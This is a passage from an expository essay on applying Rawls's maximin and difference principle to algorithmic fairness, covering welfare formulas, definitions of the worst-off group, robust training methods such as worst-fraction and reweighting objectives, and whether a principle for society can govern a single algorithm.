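In tests with simple models on five data sets, raising $\lambda$ lowered the largest loss and raised the average loss most clearly on COMPAS and the US crime data. On the other three, the largest loss hardly improved. On COMPAS, neural networks could have a much lower largest loss than the simple model for the same average. However, Rigobon measured these losses on the training sample, so the networks may partly have memorised hard cases. Focusing on the single worst prediction also gives any mislabelled record great influence.

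The game that Cousins describes, in which an adversary decides which position the designer of a society will occupy, also produces formulas between maximin and the average:

- If the adversary controls only a share $\beta$ of the probability, the result is the mix of mean and minimum.
- If the adversary has a fixed list of probabilities and decides only which position gets which, the result is a Gini-type formula.

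A power mean requires both a limited adversary and a designer's payoff that rises more slowly at higher levels of welfare, as in the prioritarian formula.

These results give some of the weights a factual basis. A utilitarian who knows the sizes of the groups a system will serve, but not which group has which size, has a reason to use Gini weights. That reason disappears once they learn which size belongs to which group. Prioritarians, who think the worse off have a stronger moral claim, would still want the extra weight, so uncertainty can't justify everything they want.

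### What choosing a parameter settles

Each formula switches from policy A to policy B at some value of its parameter. In the table, each group's loss under Rigobon's objective is 100 minus its score.

| Formula | What someone has to decide | B beats A when |
|---|---|---|
| Power mean | How much a better-off person may lose for each point a worse-off person gains | $p$ is below −0.76 |
| Mean mixed with minimum | How much weight to reserve for the lowest level | $\beta$ is above 0.31 |
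| Hooker and Williams | How close to the lowest level counts as disadvantaged | $\Delta$ is above 22.5 |
| Reversed threshold | How far above the lowest level further gains stop counting | $\Delta$ is below 35 |
| Rigobon | How much risk people would accept behind the veil | $\lambda$ is above 0.03 |

Adding a parameter mostly shifts the dispute to what its value should be, because a utilitarian and a defender of maximin can use the same formula and insist on opposite ends of its range. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) proposes orderings meant to respect both the claims of large numbers of people and those of the very poor, but the planner must still choose a weight and a poverty threshold.

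Still, the dispute becomes more precise. At its switching point, the power mean gives a point for the third group under policy A about 3.4 times the weight of a point for the second. The ratio is 3.2 for Rigobon's objective and 2.3 for the mix of mean and minimum. So people who prefer different formulas may agree about a particular case if they roughly agree on how much priority the worse off deserve.

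Kim and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers a short list of policies instead of asking them to choose a value of $p$. Their algorithm finds a set in which, for every $p$ up to 1, at least one policy achieves a given fraction of the best possible result. In a public health example, three policies were enough to guarantee 60% of the best result. Staff could then compare how each policy would affect people of different ages and levels of education. But 60% is a loose guarantee, and a stricter one generally needs a longer list.

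### Evidence about people's judgements

On reflection, people appear to reject both ends of the range. *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) reports a questionnaire study in which a majority of participants rejected both the tyranny of aggregation and the tyranny of non-aggregation. Rejecting both can conflict with other standard principles, such as replication invariance. Surveys can therefore show which principles people would give up, but may not yield a formula that fits every answer.

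Choices between specific distributions can narrow the range of possible values for $p$. Someone who judges by a power mean and prefers policy B to policy A must have a $p$ below −0.76. If the same person would rather leave three groups at 55, 100 and 100 than put them all at 56, their $p$ must also be above about −61. More choices of this kind would narrow the range further, as long as they were consistent.

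Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, show that a computer can estimate $p$ from such comparisons, even when some answers are wrong. They tested this with data on how 18 people involved in a US food-donation service valued different deliveries. But they chose $p$ themselves and generated the judgements from it, so the test shows that the method can recover a known value, not what the service's staff believe. The estimates also varied more when $p$ was negative, where the formula gives strong priority to the worst off.

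Past decisions may reflect habit, pressure or prejudice, so they are a doubtful guide to what $p$ should be. Better evidence would come from asking both a system's operators and the people it affects to compare realistic outcomes and reconsider any answers that conflict. The questions should vary the number of people who gain, because a weight that seems right for three groups may give an unacceptable answer for millions. They should also separate choices about one's own risks from trade-offs between other people.

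The answers don't have to agree on a single value of $p$. In the example, policy B achieves at least 90% of the best possible power mean for every $p$ up to 1, while policy A achieves only 73% under maximin. An agency that couldn't settle on a value would therefore have a reason to choose B, unless it was confident that only the total mattered.

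## Who the worst off are

A formula that protects the lowest level has to compare a list of people or groups, and changing the list can change the result. Of the earlier policies, A gives three groups 90, 80 and 40, while B gives them 70, 65 and 55, so maximin ranks B higher. But the 55 might be an average, with half of the third group at 85 and the other half at 25. If everyone in that group is at 40 under A, counting each half as a separate group makes the lowest level 40 under A and 25 under B, so maximin ranks A higher.

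### A social position or a high error rate

Rawls admitted that defining the least fortunate group was a "serious difficulty". He meant the people whose class, natural endowments and luck give them the poorest prospects over a whole life. He considered only differences within a normal range, which excludes serious disabilities. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (Tungodden and Vallentyne, 2006), he considered defining the group as everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, or everyone with less than the average unskilled worker. He accepted that any such line would be partly ad hoc.

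In machine learning, the worst off are usually the demographic group with the highest error, though the groups need not be people. In the bike-rental experiment by Diana and colleagues, they were seasons. A credit model might be wrong about 12% of self-employed people, whose incomes vary, and 7% of low-paid hourly workers. Minimax training would focus on reducing the error for the self-employed, although the hourly workers may have much poorer prospects. A trainee doctor and a cleaner might earn the same this year, so a model that uses only current income could not distinguish them. Rawls would count only the cleaner among the least advantaged, because he compares people's prospects over their whole lives.

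Rawls's definition can also leave out the people who most need protection from a particular system. For example, a speech recogniser may work worst for someone whose disability affects their speech, and that person may fall outside the range of abilities Rawls treats as normal.

### Definitions that collapse towards leximin

Rawls meant his principle to apply to the least advantaged group, not only to the single worst-off person. He called it a "limited aggregative principle", which allows gains and losses to offset each other within that group but gives the group absolute priority over everyone else. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that several natural ways of defining the group leave almost no room for such offsetting.

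They make two weak assumptions about the principle. The first is that option A is more just than option B if everyone who is in the least advantaged group under either option does at least as well under A, and at least one of them does better. The second is that judgements of what is more just never form a cycle.

Suppose the least advantaged are those below the average, and three people can have these levels:

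| Option | Levels | Average | Who is below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40, 90, 95 | 75 | First person |
| Q | 44, 48, 48 | 46.7 | First person |
| R | 50, 50, 60 | 53.3 | First and second person |

Q is more just than P, because the first person, the only one below average in either, gains 4 points. R is more just than Q, because the first and second person both gain. Someone who allows offsetting might still prefer P to R, because the first two people have 130 points between them under P and only 100 under R, but that preference would make the ranking circular.

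The same thing happens if the worst-off person falls below a cutoff set at the average, the median or another percentile, or at a fraction of one of these, such as Rawls's suggestion of half the median. An option that gives the worst-off person less can then never rank higher under the principle.

Tungodden and Vallentyne's solution is, apart from how it breaks ties, the reversed threshold formula in Chen and Hooker's survey, which ignores points more than a set distance above the lowest level. If the cutoff is 5 points above the lowest level, levels of 1, 5 and 10 count as 1, 5 and 6, for a total of 12. Levels of 2, 2 and 10 count as 2, 2 and 7, for a total of 11. The first option therefore ranks higher, even though its minimum is lower.

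A weakness of this solution is that it gives the two options in the example different cutoffs, 6 and 7. Tungodden and Vallentyne are inclined to think that a comparison should use one cutoff for both options, but their formula then produces circular rankings. They could not determine whether any other formula would avoid both the circularity and the collapse.

### Refused claims and people nobody scores

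Grouping people by how a system treated them creates a different problem. Suppose 1,000 people buy insurance against a loss of $10,000, and 50 of them suffer it. The insurer uses a model to assess claims, pays 45 and wrongly refuses 5. A premium of $450 each exactly covers the payments.

| Outcome | People | Cost without insurance | Cost with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss | 950 | $0 | $450 |
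| Loss, claim paid | 45 | $10,000 | $450 |
| Loss, claim refused | 5 | $10,000 | $10,450 |

The five people whose claims the insurer refused lose $10,000 plus the premium, whereas without insurance nobody would lose more than $10,000. If these five count as the least advantaged, maximin rules out the whole scheme. It would also rule out any other scheme that charged a premium and wrongly refused even one claim.

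This conclusion is hard to accept because nearly everyone would want the insurance. Before anyone knows who will suffer a loss, each person's expected cost is $500 with or without the scheme, but the scheme cuts the chance of bearing the $10,000 loss from 5% to 0.5%. One way to avoid rejecting the scheme is to compare average costs between groups that exist before the model judges anyone.

Such a comparison can still reveal an injustice in who gets refused. If all five refusals were within a group of 100 customers with limited English, that group's average cost would be $950, compared with $500 without insurance, and the scheme would rightly fail the test.

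Designers must also decide whose interests count. Rawls could include everyone in a society, but a model's loss usually covers only the people it scores. A model that predicts reoffending also affects possible victims, taxpayers who pay for needless detention, and citizens who live under a system they may think unfair. A hiring model affects future colleagues, and a book recommender affects authors. Any of these people could be worse off than everyone in the data. A designer can add a separate loss for them but has to estimate it, and no formula determines which groups to include.

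### When a badly served group leaves

People who give up on a system also disappear from its data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that retrains on whoever is still using it. If $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

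where $R_k$ is the group's average loss, $\nu$ is the share of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers.

In one of their examples, a service chooses a single setting for two groups, one that wants −1 and one that wants 1. Group $k$'s loss, $R_k$, is the squared distance between the setting and its preference, and a share $e^{-R_k}$ of its users stays. If the groups are equal in size, ordinary training, which minimizes average loss, chooses 0, and 37% of each group stays. If 55% of users want −1 and 45% want 1, the setting moves to −0.1, and 44% of the larger group stays but only 30% of the smaller one. Equal treatment is therefore unstable, and a small imbalance grows even if the same number of people join each group.

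They also simulated a classifier that initially served two equal-sized groups equally well. With ordinary training, its accuracy for one group usually fell sharply after about 300 rounds.

Their remedy doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group, only a minimum size $\alpha$ for the groups to protect. It minimises the worst average loss under any reweighting of the data within a certain distance of the original. The distance is large enough to include every group with at least that share of the users, so the result is an upper bound on each such group's loss. For a model $h$, the bound is

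$$\min_{\eta}\;\left\{\, C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell(h; z)-\eta,\;0)^2\big]} + \eta \,\right\}$$

where $C$ rises as $\alpha$ falls. Losses below $\eta$ count for nothing, and the penalty for larger ones depends on the square of the excess. In the simulated classifier, this kept the group's accuracy at about 80%.

The main test with people used the text-prediction system that Lundgard criticised. Hashimoto and colleagues trained ten versions on 366,361 tweets, with different shares of African-American English, and collected feedback from 1,000 online workers. For the minority dialect, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Results for the majority dialect were slightly worse. They then simulated how the user base would change, without observing whether minority users left or stayed.

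The workers' comments suggested that they valued correct slang more than correct common words, a preference the training loss didn't reflect. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the minorities it protects may differ from groups known to suffer discrimination.

### Averaging the worst-off fraction

A simpler objective is the average loss of the worst-off fraction, known as conditional value at risk. If $\ell_{[1]}$ is the largest of $n$ losses, $\ell_{[2]}$ the next largest, and so on, the average for the worst share $\alpha$ is

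$$\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{k=1}^{\alpha n} \ell_{[k]}$$

If ten people have losses of 1 to 10, the mean is 5.5, the worst fifth averages 9.5 and the maximum is 10. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that the worst-fifth average is also an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fifth of the population, even if we don't know who is in the group. In this example, no group of two or more people can average more than 9.5.

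The bound can be far above the worse-served group's average loss. Suppose ten people have losses of 1 to 10, so the worst half averages 8. If one group has the losses from 1 to 5 and the other has those from 6 to 10, the worse-served group also averages 8, and the bound is exact. If one group has the odd losses and the other has the even ones, the worse-served group averages only 6, but the bound is still 8. Training then concentrates on people from both groups who happen to do badly.

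The objective also works poorly when the loss only records whether a prediction is right or wrong. If a model is wrong about 25% of people, everyone in the worst fifth gets a wrong prediction, and reducing the error rate to 21% doesn't change that. Designers therefore need a loss that measures how wrong each prediction was.

Tungodden and Vallentyne reject definitions like "the poorest fifth" because people at the same level can fall on opposite sides of the line. This matters less for training, since the average loss of the group is the same whichever of the tied people it includes. A fixed fraction also avoids the collapse towards leximin. With ten people, minimising the average loss of the worst-off fifth favours an option whose two largest losses are 10 and 2 (an average of 6) over one where both are 9, although the worst-off person does worse.

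Designers can define the worst off as the few known groups with the highest loss. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) describes minimising the average loss of these groups, so that one unusual group doesn't determine the whole model.

### Outliers and mislabelled cases

A person can have a high loss because the model serves them badly or because their record is wrong. If the people with losses of 9 and 10 in the earlier example have false labels, the worst fifth contains nobody the model fails. Training will push the model to reproduce those two errors, to the detriment of the people whose losses of 7 and 8 are genuine.

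*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on the COMPAS reoffending data. Worst-fraction training and Hashimoto's method were both less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated. When the researchers removed the 1,000 cases hardest to fit, about a fifth of the training data, both methods became accurate and stable. When they then reversed 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training became only slightly less accurate, but the other two methods became much worse again.

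Reversing the labels provides more convincing evidence than removing the hardest cases, because the removal may also have excluded people whose behaviour was unusual but correctly recorded. Zhai and colleagues partly concede this.

Their own method leaves out a small share of the highest losses at each step and applies the worst-fraction objective to the rest. The table gives percentage accuracy for the worst-served of several overlapping groups.

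| Data | Ordinary training | Worst fraction | Worst fraction without the highest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA photographs | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| Online comments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

The improvement on CelebA from worst-fraction training came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, so ignoring the highest 1% of losses, as Zhai and colleagues did in some tests, could also exclude that entire group, which the method should protect.

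Zhai and colleagues trained their models without group labels but still needed the labels to choose among them, which they did by checking each group's accuracy on separate data. None of the methods they tried for choosing without labels worked well. The results therefore show what is possible when a designer knows the groups but leaves them out of training, which is an easier problem than not knowing them.

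### Errors that share a pattern

Another way to avoid bad records is to look for errors that have something in common. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, set a second model against the first. This adversary sees each person's features and correct answer, though not their race or sex, and learns a function $f$ that is higher where the first model makes large errors. Person $i$'s weight in training is then

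$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j, y_j)}$$

The adversary in their experiments was a simple linear model, so it couldn't single out arbitrary individuals. Random recording errors are scattered among all kinds of people, so they are harder for it to detect than errors concentrated in, say, a few postcodes.

Lahoti and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On US census income data, their method raised the lowest AUC of any group from 0.867 to 0.881 and the smallest group's AUC from 0.875 to 0.942. The lowest AUC rose from 0.790 to 0.798 on law school data but fell from 0.674 to 0.658 on COMPAS. Hashimoto's method did worse on all three datasets.

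The difference probably depends on how much the other features reveal about group membership. A linear model could predict race correctly for 90% of people in the income data and 94% in the law school data, but only 61% in COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues also suspect that the COMPAS labels are unreliable. Their method still performs worse when labels are wrong, and it can't help a group whose membership isn't reflected in the data. An operator without group labels also can't check whether the method has worked.

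### How badly people fare and which groups they come from

These methods find people with high losses, regardless of whether they belong to a disadvantaged group. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that how badly the worst off fare and which groups they come from are separate questions, and that a fair system must account for both.

Hourly wages could be distributed in two ways between groups A and B, whose members have similar talents and motivation. In a mixed distribution, the three people in group A earn €10, €30 and €50, and the three in group B earn €20, €40 and €60. In a divided one, group A earns €40, €50 and €60, and group B earns €10, €20 and €30. Maximin and leximin rank the two distributions equally because the six wages are the same. Neither rule takes into account that group B, which is already marginalised, receives the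 three lowest wages in the divided distribution.

Maximising the worst-off group's average would favour the mixed distribution, where that average is €30 instead of €20. But group averages can hide the people in the greatest need. If nine members of one group are at 90 and the tenth is at 10, their average is 82. If everyone in a second group is at 60, group maximin gives priority to the second group, even though the worst-off person is in the first.

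Hertweck and colleagues therefore propose measuring the average level of the worst-off 5% of individuals, whatever group they belong to. A second test checks whether people from each group are equally likely to be in that 5%, or whether the worst-off 5% within each group do equally well.

The second test can conflict with the first, because a system might make the worst-off 5% better off while more of them come from one group. Requiring equality also brings back levelling down, since an operator could pass the test by making more people in the better-off group badly off. Hertweck and colleagues discuss instead requiring a minimum for each group's worst-off 5%, which avoids levelling down but allows some inequality between groups above the minimum.

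### People who belong to several groups

Both tests depend on how finely a designer divides the population. Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of White women and 20% of men of other races, but never about White men or women of other races. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 10% for White people, for people of other races, for men and for women, so the disparity appears only when race and gender are combined.

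Multi-group learning aims to serve all such groups with one model. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) defines the goal as doing nearly as well for every group as the best available model for that group, even when there are infinitely many overlapping groups. This doesn't require deciding who is worst off, but unlike minimax, it gives no extra priority to a group whose best achievable result is poor.

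Protecting more groups requires more data. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that in some cases the unavoidable margin of error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 would raise it by a factor of about 1.7. Overlap between groups can matter more than how many there are. In *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026), where the learner is told in advance which cases it will have to predict, serving groups with no shared members together does not reduce accuracy for any of them. Any loss of accuracy comes from groups that share members.

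Group size is a stricter limit. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) finds that if each group has an available model that is perfectly accurate for it, halving a group's error takes about twice as many examples from that group. Otherwise, halving the gap to the best model takes about four times as many. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026) proves a worst-case limit on how well a recommender can serve a group, which depends on how often the group's members arrive. It also argues against adding up the losses of overlapping groups, because a person in three groups would be counted three times.

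### Data that would help to choose a definition

An auditor could apply each definition to the same population and check whether they all identify the same people as worst off. This would require several years of records on losses, group memberships, income, wealth, and whether people stopped using the system. A trusted third party could hold the sensitive data. If the group with the highest error also had the worst life prospects, minimax training would at least target the people Rawls had in mind.

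The records would also show whether the same people keep having the highest losses. If the worst-off 5% changed from year to year and had nothing in common, their bad results would be mostly chance, as in the insurance example, and comparing expectations would be reasonable. If the same people kept reappearing, there would be a case for treating them as a group even if no demographic category described them. Checking a random sample of their records by hand would show how many of the records were wrong.

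The auditor would also have to allow for chance when ranking small groups. Among 100 separate groups of 40 people, all with a true error rate of 10%, the highest measured error rate would probably be above 20%. A second year of data would show whether a group that ranked worst was really worse served than the others.

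## Whether a principle for a society can govern one algorithm

Rawls compared how people fare under all of a society's institutions together, so an auditor needs records from outside an algorithmic system to identify the people he would count as least advantaged. Some critics conclude that maximin doesn't belong inside an individual algorithm.

### Judging institutions as one scheme

Rawls later explained that he applied his principles to the basic structure because ordinary dealings can gradually undermine fair conditions even when everyone follows the rules (quoted in Westerstrand, 2025, *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*). A single job contract may look fair, but over time thousands of contracts and sales can leave some people with so little that they have to accept any terms. No employer can prevent this alone, so Rawls gave the task to institutions such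 as the tax system.

*Why the Basic Structure?* explains that the difference principle doesn't apply directly to choices people make within the basic structure, so they can act justly by following its rules and helping to sustain it. A baker, for example, doesn't have to set the price of bread to benefit the poorest customer as much as possible. If a lender is like the baker, it doesn't have to design its model to benefit the poorest applicant as much as possible either.

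Many proposals for fair algorithms apply Rawls's rule more directly. In *MinMax fairness*, for example, Barsotti and Koçer (2022) derive a remedy for algorithmic bias from his theory. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) defends such uses by arguing that his ideas apply beyond the institutions he was writing about. The rule can be useful elsewhere, but Rawls's reasons for it may not apply there. The strains of commitment, for instance, come from terms that people must live under permanently, whereas a customer can leave a film recommender at any time.

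Hertweck and colleagues call the rule "maximin" when they use it in other settings, because the difference principle is maximin applied in a particular context under specific conditions. In *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, Gibson similarly finds it unclear how giving absolute priority to the worst-off patient relates to Rawls's considered view. Calling the rule "maximin" avoids misrepresenting Rawls, but designers still need their own argument for it.

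### Two choices that leave everyone worse off

Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that many proposals depend on the unstated assumption that if every algorithm satisfies the difference principle in its own area, society as a whole satisfies it too. Franke rejects this assumption because the principle can fail for society as a whole even when it holds in every area.

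Suppose a city uses separate algorithms for job training and childcare, and both programmes serve two neighbourhoods, East and West. The training programme can give East 2 points and West 5, or give each 3. The childcare programme can give East 5 and West 2, or give each 3. Maximin chooses the equal option both times, since a minimum of 3 is better than 2.

| Training (East, West) | Childcare (East, West) | East's total | West's total |
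|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 5 | 3, 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 7 | 7 |

Both neighbourhoods end up with 6 points, although the two options that maximin rejected would have given them 7 each. Maximin would have chosen those options if it had been applied to the totals. Leximin makes the same choices as maximin here, so adding a tie-breaking rule can't solve the problem.

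Some published examples are less convincing because they depend on ties. They assume that maximin ranks giving two people 2 each above giving one 2 and the other 5. The lowest level is 2 in both cases, so maximin ranks them equally. Leximin ranks the unequal option higher and so avoids the bad result that these examples describe.

Maximising a plain sum avoids the aggregation problem. It means choosing the unequal option in both programmes, because 7 points are more than 6, and this gives the highest total. As long as one choice doesn't affect what is possible in another, maximising the sum in each part also maximises the sum overall. But it doesn't protect a neighbourhood that keeps losing.

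Milder forms of priority reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the city example, maximizing a power mean selects the equal options only if $p$ is below about −0.51. The geometric mean ($p = 0$) therefore yields 7 points each, while the harmonic mean ($p = -1$) yields 6, as maximin does.

Other theories of fairness have the same problem. Suppose two firms owe money to the same two creditors, and each firm divides what it can pay in proportion to what it owes them. The first owes them $10 and $20 but has only $15, so it pays them $5 and $10. The second owes them $20 and $10 and pays in full. Each creditor was owed $30 in total, but one gets $25 and the other gets $20. In *Fairness and Aggregation*, Paseau and Saunders (2015) prove that no non-trivial theory of fairness can guarantee that fair parts make a fair whole, though they don't intend this as a criticism of any particular theory.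 In *Theories of Fairness and Aggregation*, Wintein and Heilmann (2018) reply that some theories do provide this guarantee. These theories are based on cooperative game theory, which studies how groups divide what they gain together. So the proof doesn't cover every theory, but anyone who divides things piece by piece has to check that the total is fair.

### Repeated decisions and repeated losers

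Another argument against local maximin is that gains and losses even out over many independent decisions, as in the earlier example of a platform's 100 changes. One published version compares two lotteries with the same worst prize, so it has the same fault as the examples that depend on ties. In a better version, an algorithm chooses 100 times between giving everyone 2 points and giving 5 points to a random half of the people and 1 point to the rest. Maximin applied to each person's result selects the 2 points every time, although almost everyone would end up with more under the other option.

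This objection is strong against protecting whoever happens to do worst in each decision, but much weaker against comparing people's expectations, as Rawls favoured. Before each draw, everyone expects 3 points from the unequal option, so maximising the lowest expectation means choosing that option. Rawls also distinguished a criterion for sharing things between people from a rule for taking risks, and the 100 draws are mostly a matter of risk.

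The neighbourhood example is harder to answer this way, because East and West are lasting groups with different expectations. Maximin fails there because a different neighbourhood does worse in each programme. If the same group is worst off in every decision, whichever option the algorithm chooses, maximising that group's level each time also maximises its total. Local maximin then gives the right result overall, provided the decisions don't affect one another.

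Many algorithms are closer to that situation than to a series of lotteries. Suppose that in each of the 100 decisions, half of the population has an 80% chance of getting 5 points and the other half has only a 20% chance. People in the disadvantaged half expect 180 points from the unequal option, less than the guaranteed 200, and about 87% of them would end up below 200. Applied to the two groups' expectations, maximin selects the safe option, as it should. If the disadvantaged half's chance rose above 25%, the unequal option would be better for them and maximin would select it.

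We therefore can't assume that harms from different decisions are independent, or that they are linked. A credit record may affect loans, insurance and job applications, so one error can harm the same person several times. The more often this happens to a group, the stronger the case for a local rule that protects it.

### Algorithms that belong to the basic structure

Some algorithms may be so important that Rawls's principles apply to them anyway. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) identifies two grounds in Rawls for holding an institution to principles of distributive justice. The institution may be needed to keep background conditions fair over time, or it may profoundly affect people's life chances. Gabriel argues that AI systems used in welfare, credit and insurance now meet both conditions. It then makes sense to ask whether such a system does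 at least as much for the least advantaged people it affects as any other possible design would.

Gabriel is less certain about search engines and recommenders. They can shape what people believe and want, but it isn't clear that keeping background conditions fair depends on them. Rawls left the media outside the basic structure, yet required them to respect the fair value of political liberties. Recommenders could have a similar status, with limits on what they may do but no duty to maximise the position of the worst off.

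The argument is strongest for an algorithm that runs a whole tax and benefits system. If one algorithm set every household's income tax, paid the household's benefits and adjusted its health premiums, it could compare combined results instead of treating each payment separately. In the city example, it could choose 7 points for each neighbourhood.

Even an algorithm that belongs to society's basic structure doesn't control everything that affects the worst-off. Suppose it raises the poorest households' income from $11,000 to $12,000, but a separate housing agency withdraws $1,500 of rent support from anyone above $11,500. These households end up $500 worse off, although the algorithm's data show a gain of $1,000. Belonging to the basic structure therefore doesn't justify applying the difference principle to the algorithm's data alone.

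Lawyers have a similar dispute about private law. According to *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana*, Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana hold that the difference principle should help determine property, contract and tort law. Legislators could accept this without favouring the poorer party in every contract, by choosing the contract rules that leave the worst off in the best position after taxes and benefits. A designer could likewise treat a credit model as one part of a larger scheme.

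### Whether companies have the same duties

Westerstrand argues that providers of influential digital systems belong to the basic structure too. People looking for work or appearing in court can rarely avoid the algorithms that others use to assess them, and private companies often choose the standards. For example, the company behind COMPAS chose the definition of fairness it used to defend the tool's predictions.

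Westerstrand attributes to Singer the opposing view that companies don't belong to the basic structure and that the state should regulate them from outside. Westerstrand replies that Rawls included the family, which can't make laws, so the power to make laws can't be the test for membership. Westerstrand also doubts that regulation is enough, because companies lobby to weaken the rules and regulators often discover the combined effects of complex systems only after companies have released those systems.

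These are good reasons to give companies some responsibility for justice, but they don't show that each company should build maximin into its models. Rawls warns that fair dealings can together undermine background conditions, even though no single company might cause the harm. His warning more directly supports examining companies' combined effects than giving each company a maximin objective.

Westerstrand's proposals go beyond changing an algorithm's objective. Companies would first remove violations of basic liberties and equal opportunity, then look for ways to benefit the least advantaged, including through their choice of business model. They would also deliberate with regulators and citizens. Westerstrand expects this to be compatible with profit, but some of the evidence is weak. In one Deloitte survey, 89% of senior executives agreed that their organisation's ethical and governance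 structures encouraged innovation, but the survey measured executives' opinions of their own organisations, not whether helping the least advantaged is profitable.

Rawls's principles are for free persons who can form and revise their own aims, and Schultz (2026), in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, argues that a system built on predicting people can't treat them as free. If this is right, changing the objective won't make such a system Rawlsian. But a human judge who estimates whether a defendant will flee is also making a prediction, so the objection seems to apply mainly to decisions in which nobody gives or hears any reason besides the prediction.

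### Acting when nobody controls the whole

The two programmes in the city example can reach 7 points each without a common manager or control over each other, but they need a shared aim and each other's results. If the training staff announce that they have given East 2 points and West 5, the childcare staff can add their own options to those figures. They would then choose 5 for East and 2 for West, because the alternative leaves East with a total of only 5.

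Without that information, the equal option can be the best choice even for staff who care only about the totals. Suppose the training staff want the lowest total to be as high as possible on average, and have to guess what the childcare programme will do. They should choose the unequal option only if they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that the childcare programme will do the same. Otherwise, choosing the unequal option would probably leave East with 5 points instead of 6.

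This gives designers a limited defence of local maximin. It can be a sensible policy when they don't know what other systems will do and can't coordinate with them. The defence fails once they could reasonably get that information.

Local rules also have some experimental support. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm Learning Agents* describes simulated agents that harvest resources and use maximin when they decide how to act. The worst-off agent did better in their society than in societies of agents without the rule, and overall welfare was higher too. But the agents shared one small environment and could each take their effects on the others into account, which a lender and a hospital can seldom do.

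*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), the published response to Franke, agrees that applying the principle locally isn't enough to make a society fair, and supports this with examples and simulations. It suggests that measures beyond algorithms, such as taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income, may do more to reduce inequality.

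That may well be true, but a hospital would still have to decide which patients its model should serve best. Gabriel also argues that redistribution afterwards can't replace fair design. Some losses, especially to people's self-respect, are hard to repair with money. A city could tax wealth more heavily and also check whether its algorithms keep failing the same neighbourhood.

### Starting from an ideal or from a complaint

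In political philosophy, ideal theory is the attempt to work out principles for a just society on the assumption that nearly everyone will comply with them. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that most work on fair algorithms does this on a small scale. Researchers describe a fair state of affairs, measure how far a model is from it and change the model to close the gap.

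Closing a gap without knowing its cause can make matters worse. Fazelpour and Lipton give an example from research that Lipton co-wrote, which used admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. A learning method had to give men and women favourable decisions at equal rates without using gender, so it relied on clues such as an applicant's subfield. This helped applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and disadvantaged women in machine learning, where there were fewer of them.

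Maximin ranks the available options instead of measuring their distance from an ideal, so part of this criticism doesn't apply to it. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a judge who refuses parole to everyone. The judge would pass a test of equal treatment, but any alternative that wrongly refused fewer people in every group would rank higher under maximin.

Minimax training does share another fault they identify, which is that researchers evaluate a model by its own statistics at one moment. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (Michelson, 2022) gives an example of what this can miss. When sellers' pricing algorithms collude, customers may all pay too much. Each algorithm could treat every group of customers alike, so a comparison between groups would find nothing wrong.

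Fazelpour and Lipton recommend starting with an actual injustice, finding out what causes it and deciding who has a responsibility to change it. They would then judge a remedy by its effects on the wider system over time. This approach suits a world where other institutions neglect their duties, but it requires a lot of knowledge. A lender may know that poor applicants default more often without knowing how much of this is due to low wages, bad schools or its own interest rates. Maximin can't identify these causes, though it can help in choosing among remedies once somebody has investigated them.

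### Whether capability floors have the same problem

When amounts of a resource can be added across programmes, floors combine better than maximin. If two programmes each guarantee everyone at least 2 points, everyone gets at least 4 in total. But separate floors may be stricter than necessary. A floor of 3 in each of the city's programmes forces both to use the equal option, while a single floor of 6 on the total allows each neighbourhood to get 7 points.

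Capabilities can't simply be added up across systems, because they often depend on several things working together. Suppose a clinic offers everyone an appointment between 8 and 9 a.m., and a bus company runs a service from every neighbourhood starting at 9.30. Each could pass its own test, yet a patient who depends on the bus can't see a doctor. A system can also fail its own test without harming anyone's capability. If an online form doesn't work with a screen reader but a nearby office handles the same request quickly, a blind person may still be able to get what they need.

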